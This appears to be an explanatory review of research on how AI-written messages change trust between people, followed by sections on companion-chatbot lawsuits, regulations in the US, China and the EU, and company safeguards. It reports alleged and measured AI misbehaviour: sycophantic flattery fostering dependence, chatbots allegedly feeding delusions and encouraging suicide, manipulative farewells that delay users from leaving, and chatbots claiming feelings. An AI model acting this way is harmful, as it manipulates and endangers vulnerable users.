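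When the researchers asked why John had used AI, the most common answer was that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 of the 145 recorded reasons suggested that he didn't care. The AI label lowered ratings of his competence from 4.70 to 4.09 across the four kinds of message. So people seem to rate John lower partly because they doubt his ability, and partly because they can learn less about his warmth from the message.

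The three explanations overlap, because effort can be a sign of character. A study could separate them by telling readers that John spent an hour working on the apology with a chatbot. If they penalise him mainly for a lack of effort, his rating should recover.

How much AI help the sender had may matter less than one would expect. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty both for text that AI had written and for text it had only helped with. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers thought advice from a human working with AI was no more empathic than advice from AI alone. They may assume that "AI-assisted" means AI did the work. But Zhu and Molnar cite research by Glikson and Asscher in which the penalty for an apology was smaller if the sender had used AI only to translate it or correct the grammar. People writing in a second language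 may therefore be able to avoid much of the penalty by explaining what the AI did.

### Why honesty costs the sender

In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, someone who secretly sends AI-written text would get a rating of 0.43, and someone who admits it would get −0.94. Molnar told PsyPost that people can send such messages with little risk "unless they admit that they used AI," and suggested they have little reason to admit it.

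One reason would be fear of getting caught. Suppose, as an invented figure, that readers rate someone they catch hiding AI use at −3. If *q* is the probability of being caught, the average rating for secret use is

(1 − *q*) × 0.43 + *q* × (−3) = 0.43 − 3.43*q*

Hiding AI use earns a better rating on average than admitting it, as long as the chance of being caught (*q*) is below about 40%. That chance is probably much lower, because readers rarely suspect AI use.

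Setionago (2026) reports in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that participants viewed disclosed use of AI more favourably than secret use when they compared the two. But the recipient of an email can't make that comparison, because a secret user looks like someone who wrote without AI. A man with dyslexia who mentions that ChatGPT helped with his condolence letter may seem less sincere than a friend who secretly pasted in a letter written by ChatGPT.

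### When human and machine texts are mixed

Hiding the use of AI works less well once readers know that AI wrote some of the messages they see. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) first called this the "replicant effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. They asked people to rate how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed, from 0 to 100, based on their profiles. Humans had written all the profiles, regardless of what the participants believed.

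In the first experiment, some participants thought the hosts had written all the profiles, and others thought an AI system had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6. In the second, the researchers told participants that hosts had written some of the profiles and AI had written the others. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host.

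This could have been because they suspected AI whenever a host seemed untrustworthy. For the third experiment, the researchers therefore chose 15 profiles that earlier readers had thought machine-like and 15 that had seemed human. When participants thought people had written all of them, the machine-like profiles scored 1.8 points higher than the others. Their score relative to the others fell by 3.1 points when participants were told that the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing, by 4.4 when labels identified the supposed AI profiles, and by 5.0 when participants had to judge who wrote each profile before rating the host. The 3.1-point drop was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

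These effects are small on a 100-point scale, and much smaller than the penalty Alex suffered. But the hosts who lost trust had only written in a style that readers associate with machines.

Mixing AI-written and human-written profiles may matter because it makes AI use look like a choice. In the first experiment, the website supposedly wrote everyone's profile, so readers couldn't infer anything about a particular host from the use of AI. When only some profiles are AI-written, readers can wonder why a host didn't bother to write their own. One participant called using AI "a bit lazy" and wondered what else such hosts would be lazy about. If this explanation is right, the penalty could shrink as AI use becomes normal.

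Suspicion can also affect live conversation. *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy between the effects of perceived vs. actual* (Dolan, 2023) describes an experiment with a chat tool that suggested replies. People used more positive language and saw each other more positively when they used the tool, but those who suspected their partner of using it thought less of that partner. The suspicion may have lowered their opinion, or a partner who seemed cold may have made them suspicious.

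### Promises with money at stake

Participants lose no money if they misjudge an imaginary sender, so economists have also studied AI-written messages in trust games, where a wrong judgment can cost them money. In the game used in *Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023), player A can either end the game with £1.25 for each player or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either take £3.50 and leave A with nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die that gives A £3 unless it lands on one. If B rolls, A can expect 5/6 × £3 = £2.50, so A earns more on average by trusting B when the chance that B will roll is above 50%.

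The researchers assigned 1,082 people to three versions of the game. In one, B could not communicate. In another, B could write to A first. In the third, B could write a message or choose one of five promises that ChatGPT had generated, and A knew this.

| What B could send | A trusted B | B rolled the die |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 46% |
| A message of B's own | 56% | 66% |
| B's own message or a ChatGPT promise | 51% | 76% |

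Access to ChatGPT made B more trustworthy, mainly because it raised the share of people who made promises from 56% to 82%. People kept their promises about 78% of the time, whether they had written them or picked them from the list. This differs from the apology example, where words that take no effort lose their value. People seem to feel bound by a promise even if they only selected it.

A's trust did not rise to match. B rolled 76% of the time, so trusting B was worth about £1.90 on average, yet only half of the A players did. They believed promises slightly less often when ChatGPT was available (57% instead of 62%), but chance could explain that difference. Sending no message may have reduced trust more, since only 9 of the 32 B players who sent nothing won A's trust. Not making a promise may look like a warning when making one takes a single click, though 32 people are too few to be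 sure.

*Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports two studies with 1,637 people, some of whom had an AI assistant to help them write a message before a trust game. The assistant saved them time and had little or no effect on how much others trusted them, even when the others knew about it. But Dempsey (2026), in a student thesis at Princeton, found that players earned less in trust games when AI edited their messages for tone and clarity.

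The penalty in these games is much smaller than in the questionnaires, perhaps because the players want something different from a message. Player A mainly needs to know whether a stranger will share a few pounds. Someone reading a friend's apology wants to know whether the friend cares, and the use of AI is more relevant to that question.

### Comfort with an AI label

Sympathetic messages written by AI can make people feel heard, but they are less effective when people know their source. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) found in an experiment that AI-generated replies made people feel more heard than human replies did. The AI was better at detecting emotions and offered comfort without too many practical suggestions. But people felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from AI. When replies were accurately labelled, the AI's advantage disappeared and both kinds of reply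 made people feel equally heard, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people, in which AI wrote every reply. People found replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, perhaps because readers accept that AI can recognise grief but doubt that it can feel sad too.

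These studies mostly compare a person with a machine, but trust between people depends more on what happens when a friend uses AI to write something comforting. Some participants in the nine studies suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped the supposed human author, and they found the reply less empathic. The researchers didn't control who became suspicious, so these participants may have suspected AI because the reply already felt hollow.

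In the study of medical advice, too, readers rated advice as more empathic if they thought it came from a human (*d* = 0.27), and a second study found the same pattern. The first effect is only about a sixth of the penalty in Zhu and Molnar's experiment. Patients may care less about a doctor's feelings than about a friend's, and a doctor's advice is useful even if little effort went into the wording.

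People's choices show that they want more than good wording. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* concludes that people still prefer empathy from a human, even when they rate the AI's version higher or have to wait for the human one.

### Arguments are less affected

Labeling a message as AI-generated does much less to weaken its argument. Khadpe and colleagues cite *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, by Gallegos and colleagues, in which people trusted an AI source less but found its arguments just as persuasive. Cheng's team found the same with flattering advice about quarrels.

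This is probably because readers can assess an argument for themselves. Three good reasons to build a bypass are equally good whoever wrote them. But an apology such as "I'm sorry I missed your wedding" is worth something only if the sender means it.

Readers usually can't check a headline from its wording, so they have to rely on the source, as they do with an apology. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated headlines with and without an AI label. The label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. An AI label might therefore do little to protect readers from propaganda that makes arguments, while damaging the reputation of someone who used a chatbot to thank a friend.

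### Does suspicion spread to people in general?

People can think less of one sender for using AI without becoming less trusting in general. Trust would fall more widely only if people often discovered or suspected AI use, and then became warier of other messages and of the people who send them.

The first step is in doubt because people rarely suspect AI unless something reminds them of it. Zhu and Molnar ran two experiments seven months apart, and suspicion was no more evident in the second than in the first. This is only a rough indication of change over time, because the gap was short and the experiments used different people and different messages.

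Suspicion of some messages doesn't necessarily reduce trust overall. In the third Airbnb experiment, participants who knew they were reading a mixture trusted the machine-like profiles less, but trusted the human-like ones as much as before or slightly more. The published figures imply that the average rating across all profiles was about 70 in the control group, between 70 and 71 in the two mixed groups that didn't have to judge authorship, and about 68 among participants who did. Trust seems mostly to have shifted from hosts with machine-like profiles to those with human-like ones. In the trust game, A players also trusted B about as often with ChatGPT available as without it.

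None of these experiments tested whether AI-written messages change how much people trust others in general. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their general trust, but only to control for the higher ratings that trusting people give hosts. Setionago reports that people expect others to use AI in their messages more than they would themselves, and *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations for one's own* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces people's fears about the technology to this difference. However, people can expect strangers to use AI without distrusting them.

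A better test would be to ask the same people every year whether most people can be trusted, and how often they had discovered that a message to them came from AI. If trust fell mainly among those who had discovered this, AI would be a plausible cause. A fall in a country's average trust would be much harder to interpret, because crime, politics and the economy also affect it.

Molnar's team is now testing whether people become sceptical only after a bad experience of their own. If so, trust could remain high for years while AI use spreads unnoticed, then fall as more people find out that a letter they treasured was written by a chatbot.

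## Lawsuits, laws and product safeguards

Courts and lawmakers have paid far more attention to suicide, delusions and children's companion chatbots than to everyday flattery or machine-written apologies. A family has grounds to sue over a death, but not over a slightly worse quarrel. The lawsuits could add to the research, because courts can order companies to hand over internal tests and messages, but so far nearly everything in them is an allegation.

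### The Character.AI settlement

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, in what her lawyers call the first wrongful-death case in the United States against an AI company. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14, less than a year after he began using the app. She alleged that he became addicted to its characters and that this damaged his mental health.

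Character.AI compared the case to failed lawsuits over songs, films and video games, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The company argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive speech, and that product liability law covers neither services nor ideas. The second argument matters because someone harmed by a service usually has to prove that the provider was careless, while someone injured by a defective product, such as a car with faulty brakes, may not have to prove that the manufacturer was.

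In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and rejected the free-speech defence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. She left the speech question open, saying only that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also considered whether the app was a product or a service, the subject of Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. She separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed, so a missing age check could count as a product defect but a character's opinions could not.

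In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the suit but gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Because the case was settled, no court has decided whether Character.AI contributed to Setzer's death.

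### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many more lawsuits. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was overseeing 33 of them together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The table lists the main cases, and its middle column contains only allegations.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in December 2026 |
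|---|---|---|
| Raine, August 2025 | ChatGPT isolated a 16-year-old from his family and acted as his "suicide coach" | Among the 33 coordinated cases |
| Seven suits, November 2025 | ChatGPT contributed to four deaths and to psychological harm in three living users | Among the 33 |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams, December 2025 | ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself | Among the 33 |
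| Estate of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him | In federal court, where a judge let it continue in April 2026 |
| Habib, October 2026 | ChatGPT drew a 15-year-old into dark philosophical talk and romanticised death | Among the 33 |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI broke consumer-protection law | Back in state court since September |
| Eight other states, October 2026 | OpenAI misled the public about safety, especially children's safety | Newly filed in eight state courts |

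The seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 make mostly the same claims. In the papers attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI fostered dependence by making ChatGPT remember personal details, act like a human, be more sycophantic and be constantly available. Research supports some of these claims better than others. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner increased attachment, but memory mostly did not.

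OpenAI disputes the Raine family's claims (*Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*). In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it denied causing Adam Raine's death, blamed misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In the wider litigation, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. In a federal case over a mass shooting, the company has also raised a First Amendment defence, which the plaintiff disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

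Plaintiffs who win the argument about products must still prove causation. Californian courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which need not be the only cause. This test is easier to meet than the one researchers would apply. A chatbot that made an existing illness worse could be a substantial factor, and the raters in the Vanderbilt review judged this to be its usual role. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that the illness would probably have taken a different course without the chatbot. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff who has bipolar disorder and says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. A jury would have to decide how much of the mania would have developed anyway.

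The lawsuits have moved slowly. In February 2026, a judge joined the first 12 cases and paused them until a single judge could take charge. OpenAI supported this, while the Raine family and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. Judge Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

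The states may have an easier case to prove than the families. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Such a case depends mainly on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew, and much less on what caused a particular death. The states also present sycophancy as proof that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Manipulation is harder to prove, because training on users' ratings can produce flattery without anyone intending it.

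### Rules now in force

Four sets of rules apply directly to chatbots that people talk to for company.

| Rule | Covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Companion chatbots | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; state at the start, and every three hours, that the user is not talking to a person | 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots, with extra duties towards users known to be minors | Keep a suicide protocol; disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; remind minors every three hours to take a break; keep sexual content from minors | 1 January 2026 |
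| China's Interim Measures on human-like AI | Public services that offer ongoing emotional interaction | Prevent dependence, intervene in emergencies, restrict minors' use and let users leave freely | 15 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact with people | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

New York's attorney general enforces that state's law, while California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Those figures will not measure whether the referrals make users safer.

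The EU's 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but not the duty to tell people that a chatbot is AI. It also gave makers of existing systems a few more months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The Act barely affects private messages. A friend who receives an apology written by ChatGPT won't see such a mark, and the Act's rule on labelling text covers only publications on matters of public interest. A duty to label private messages would be hard to enforce because readers seldom recognise AI writing, and people who complied would be judged more harshly for disclosing that they used AI.

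### China's broader approach

China's rules go much further than the American ones. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes them. Providers can't offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other human-like companion. They have to identify minors and move them to a restricted mode. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, read summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

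For adults, providers must watch for extreme distress and encourage the user to seek help. If someone's life seems to be in danger, the provider must contact a guardian or emergency contact. Users who show signs of dependence must get pop-ups saying that the content is AI-generated, and a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

Several articles address harms that researchers have measured. Providers must end the conversation when a user asks to leave, without trying to delay them. This would outlaw the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on five of six companion apps. Providers must also give notice before closing a service and let users copy their chat histories. Do and colleagues' study of disrupted chatbots suggests that such help can reduce distress.

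The Measures also forbid providers from catering excessively to users in ways that cause dependence or damage their real relationships. None of the other three rules comes as close to banning sycophancy. The provision will be difficult to apply because researchers disagree about how to tell excessive affirmation from appropriate support.

The most obvious gap concerns general assistants. The Measures exclude work assistants and question-and-answer services that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction, but people often begin to confide in a chatbot while using it for work. The same product could therefore fall outside the rules for one user and, arguably, inside them for another. The fines are also small, reaching 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health. The power to shut down a service is a much greater threat to a large company.

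### Proposals in the United States

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed S 9051, which would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026)). The bill needed the governor's signature to become law.

In October 2025, U.S. senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Later Senate bills are less sweeping. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, combines child safety and privacy duties with tools for parents (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children, according to News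 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, but differences with the Senate left it unclear whether the package would become law (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

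In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. This type of inquiry involves no accusation of lawbreaking, but it can provide evidence for later cases.

Many of these proposals protect only minors. But three of the five people whose deaths feature in the first eight cases against OpenAI were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). An essay in Just Security argues that the United States should learn from China and treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age. How a law defines a companion chatbot matters just as much, because a law that exempts general assistants will miss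 most personal use. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that tech companies are helping to write state rules in ways that exempt some of their main products.

### Crisis responses

Companies introduced most of their current safeguards after the first lawsuits. OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, and trained its models to recognise distress and suggest professional help or a helpline. These measures are meant to stop a chatbot from going along with a user when that is most dangerous, but they don't reduce everyday flattery or attachment.

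There is fairly good evidence that chatbots' replies have improved. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Transluce's much larger independent evaluation also found an improvement.

Neither test shows that a better reply keeps someone alive. In the Raine case, OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If so, repeated referrals were not enough while the conversation continued. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Habib family alleges a similar failure in spring 2026, after OpenAI had announced its improvements. According to their lawsuit, the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias wrote about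 suicide.

Contacting another person could help where a helpline number doesn't, but a false alarm would do more harm than a mistaken helpline message, which is a minor annoyance. A mistaken call to a parent could reveal that a teenager is gay, or teach a frightened user never to mention suicide again. Having a trained person check each case first would reduce such mistakes, but it would cause delay and let a stranger read the conversation.

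To test whether referrals work, a company could randomly vary their form. For example, it could offer some users a telephone number and others a button that connects them to a counsellor, then compare how many in each group reach a counsellor. Every user would still get a referral, so this trial would be easier to justify than one that withheld a safeguard.

### Parental controls and age checks

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. Limiting use could reduce the teenager's attachment to the chatbot, and alerting a parent could help in a crisis.

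Parental controls depend on parents who see a reason to use them. Charbel Habib said his family had felt that their son was "totally safe" with ChatGPT. A teenager can also refuse to link accounts or use a different account. The controls may therefore reach mainly families that already talk about what the children do online. If so, a simple comparison of children with and without the controls would make them look more effective than they are.

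In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18. The system doesn't rely on parents and instead uses signals such as the times of day when an account is active. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

Even an accurate system makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of those restricted would be adults, and it would miss 10 minors. A stricter system that caught 97 minors but flagged 15% of adults would restrict 135 adults, more than half of everyone restricted. Independent tests of age checks need to report both kinds of error, because a company can reduce either by accepting more of the other.

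Character.AI took the stronger step of barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, starting on 25 November 2025, after limiting their time for several weeks. Under-18s could still use other features, such as making stories. The ban directly addresses attachment and displacement, provided the age check works and teenagers don't move to another chatbot.

No one knows whether the ban made users under 18 better off. Companion chatbots have not been shown to harm the average teenager, and studies of Replika and other disrupted companions suggest that losing one can be distressing. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, before and after the change. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so if a gap in loneliness or time with friends opened after November 2025, it would be good evidence of the ban's effect.

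### Reminders

Break reminders are meant to reduce displacement, on the assumption that people lose track of time. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT for long sessions in August 2025. The laws set such long intervals that most users will never see a reminder. That may be sensible, because serious displacement is most likely among people who talk for hours. But the Californian and Chinese rules both count continuous use, so someone who has six half-hour conversations in a day may get no reminder.

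Time may also be the wrong thing to monitor, as Suh, Hadley and Saha argue. A reminder to take a break doesn't address why a person starts the next conversation.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are weak for a different reason, which is that most users already know this. Knowing how language models work didn't protect Ms. A from her delusions, and in the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label didn't weaken the effect of flattery. The laws require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but not that they tend to take the user's side. In Chandra's simulations, knowing about this tendency did protect users, but only partly.

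Such reminders could also do harm. People feel less heard when they believe a comforting reply came from AI, so an isolated person might lose some of the relief and gain nothing in its place. Interrupting someone in despair to tell them that nobody is there could be worse still. These risks are inferred from experiments on AI labels, none of which tested reminders during a crisis.

A reminder may work better straight after the chatbot claims to be conscious or in love than on a timer. Claims to have feelings were common in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected. Preventing the claim would be simpler than correcting it afterwards. A trial could compare timed reminders, reminders after a claim, and preventing the claims altogether. It could measure users' loneliness and distress as well as what they believe about the chatbot.

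### Objections to restriction

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) mainly objects that lawmakers are repeating ineffective social media policies. Ambrose argues that age verification and blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools, and that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

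Restrictions on chatbots risk cutting some people off from support. Some patients in the Danish records used chatbots constructively, and lonely people with few human contacts may have the most to lose. Bans carry this risk much more than other rules do. A requirement to let users say goodbye, or to warn them before a companion disappears, takes no support away from anyone. The choice is harder for minors because there is little good evidence on either side. Banning romantic roleplay for children would take away less than banning every companion, since a shy 15-year-old could still practise a difficult conversation.

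Age checks also reduce privacy, mostly for adults. To show that they aren't children, adults may have to give a face scan or a passport to a company that also stores their most intimate conversations. In 2025, Discord, a chat platform, said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to prove their age. A separate company could check the document, delete it and pass on only whether the user is over 18. Alternatively, the chatbot company could estimate age from behaviour and ask for documents only when the estimate is in doubt. Most people then wouldn't have to show a passport, but the company would have to analyse how everyone uses the chatbot.

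In the United States, free speech law may determine which restrictions on chatbots survive. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, a ruling that favours companies that compare chatbots to games and books. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. A rule against sexual roleplay with minors therefore looks more likely to survive in court than a ban on minors using any companion chatbot.

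Supporters of regulation reply that they want to regulate a product's design, not the opinions it expresses. Judge Conway's distinction supports their case for rules on age checks, time limits and obstacles to leaving, since these rules would apply whatever views a chatbot expressed. It gives much less support to rules against sycophancy. To enforce a law against agreeing too readily, a court would have to decide which of the chatbot's answers should have been different, which is very close to regulating what it says.
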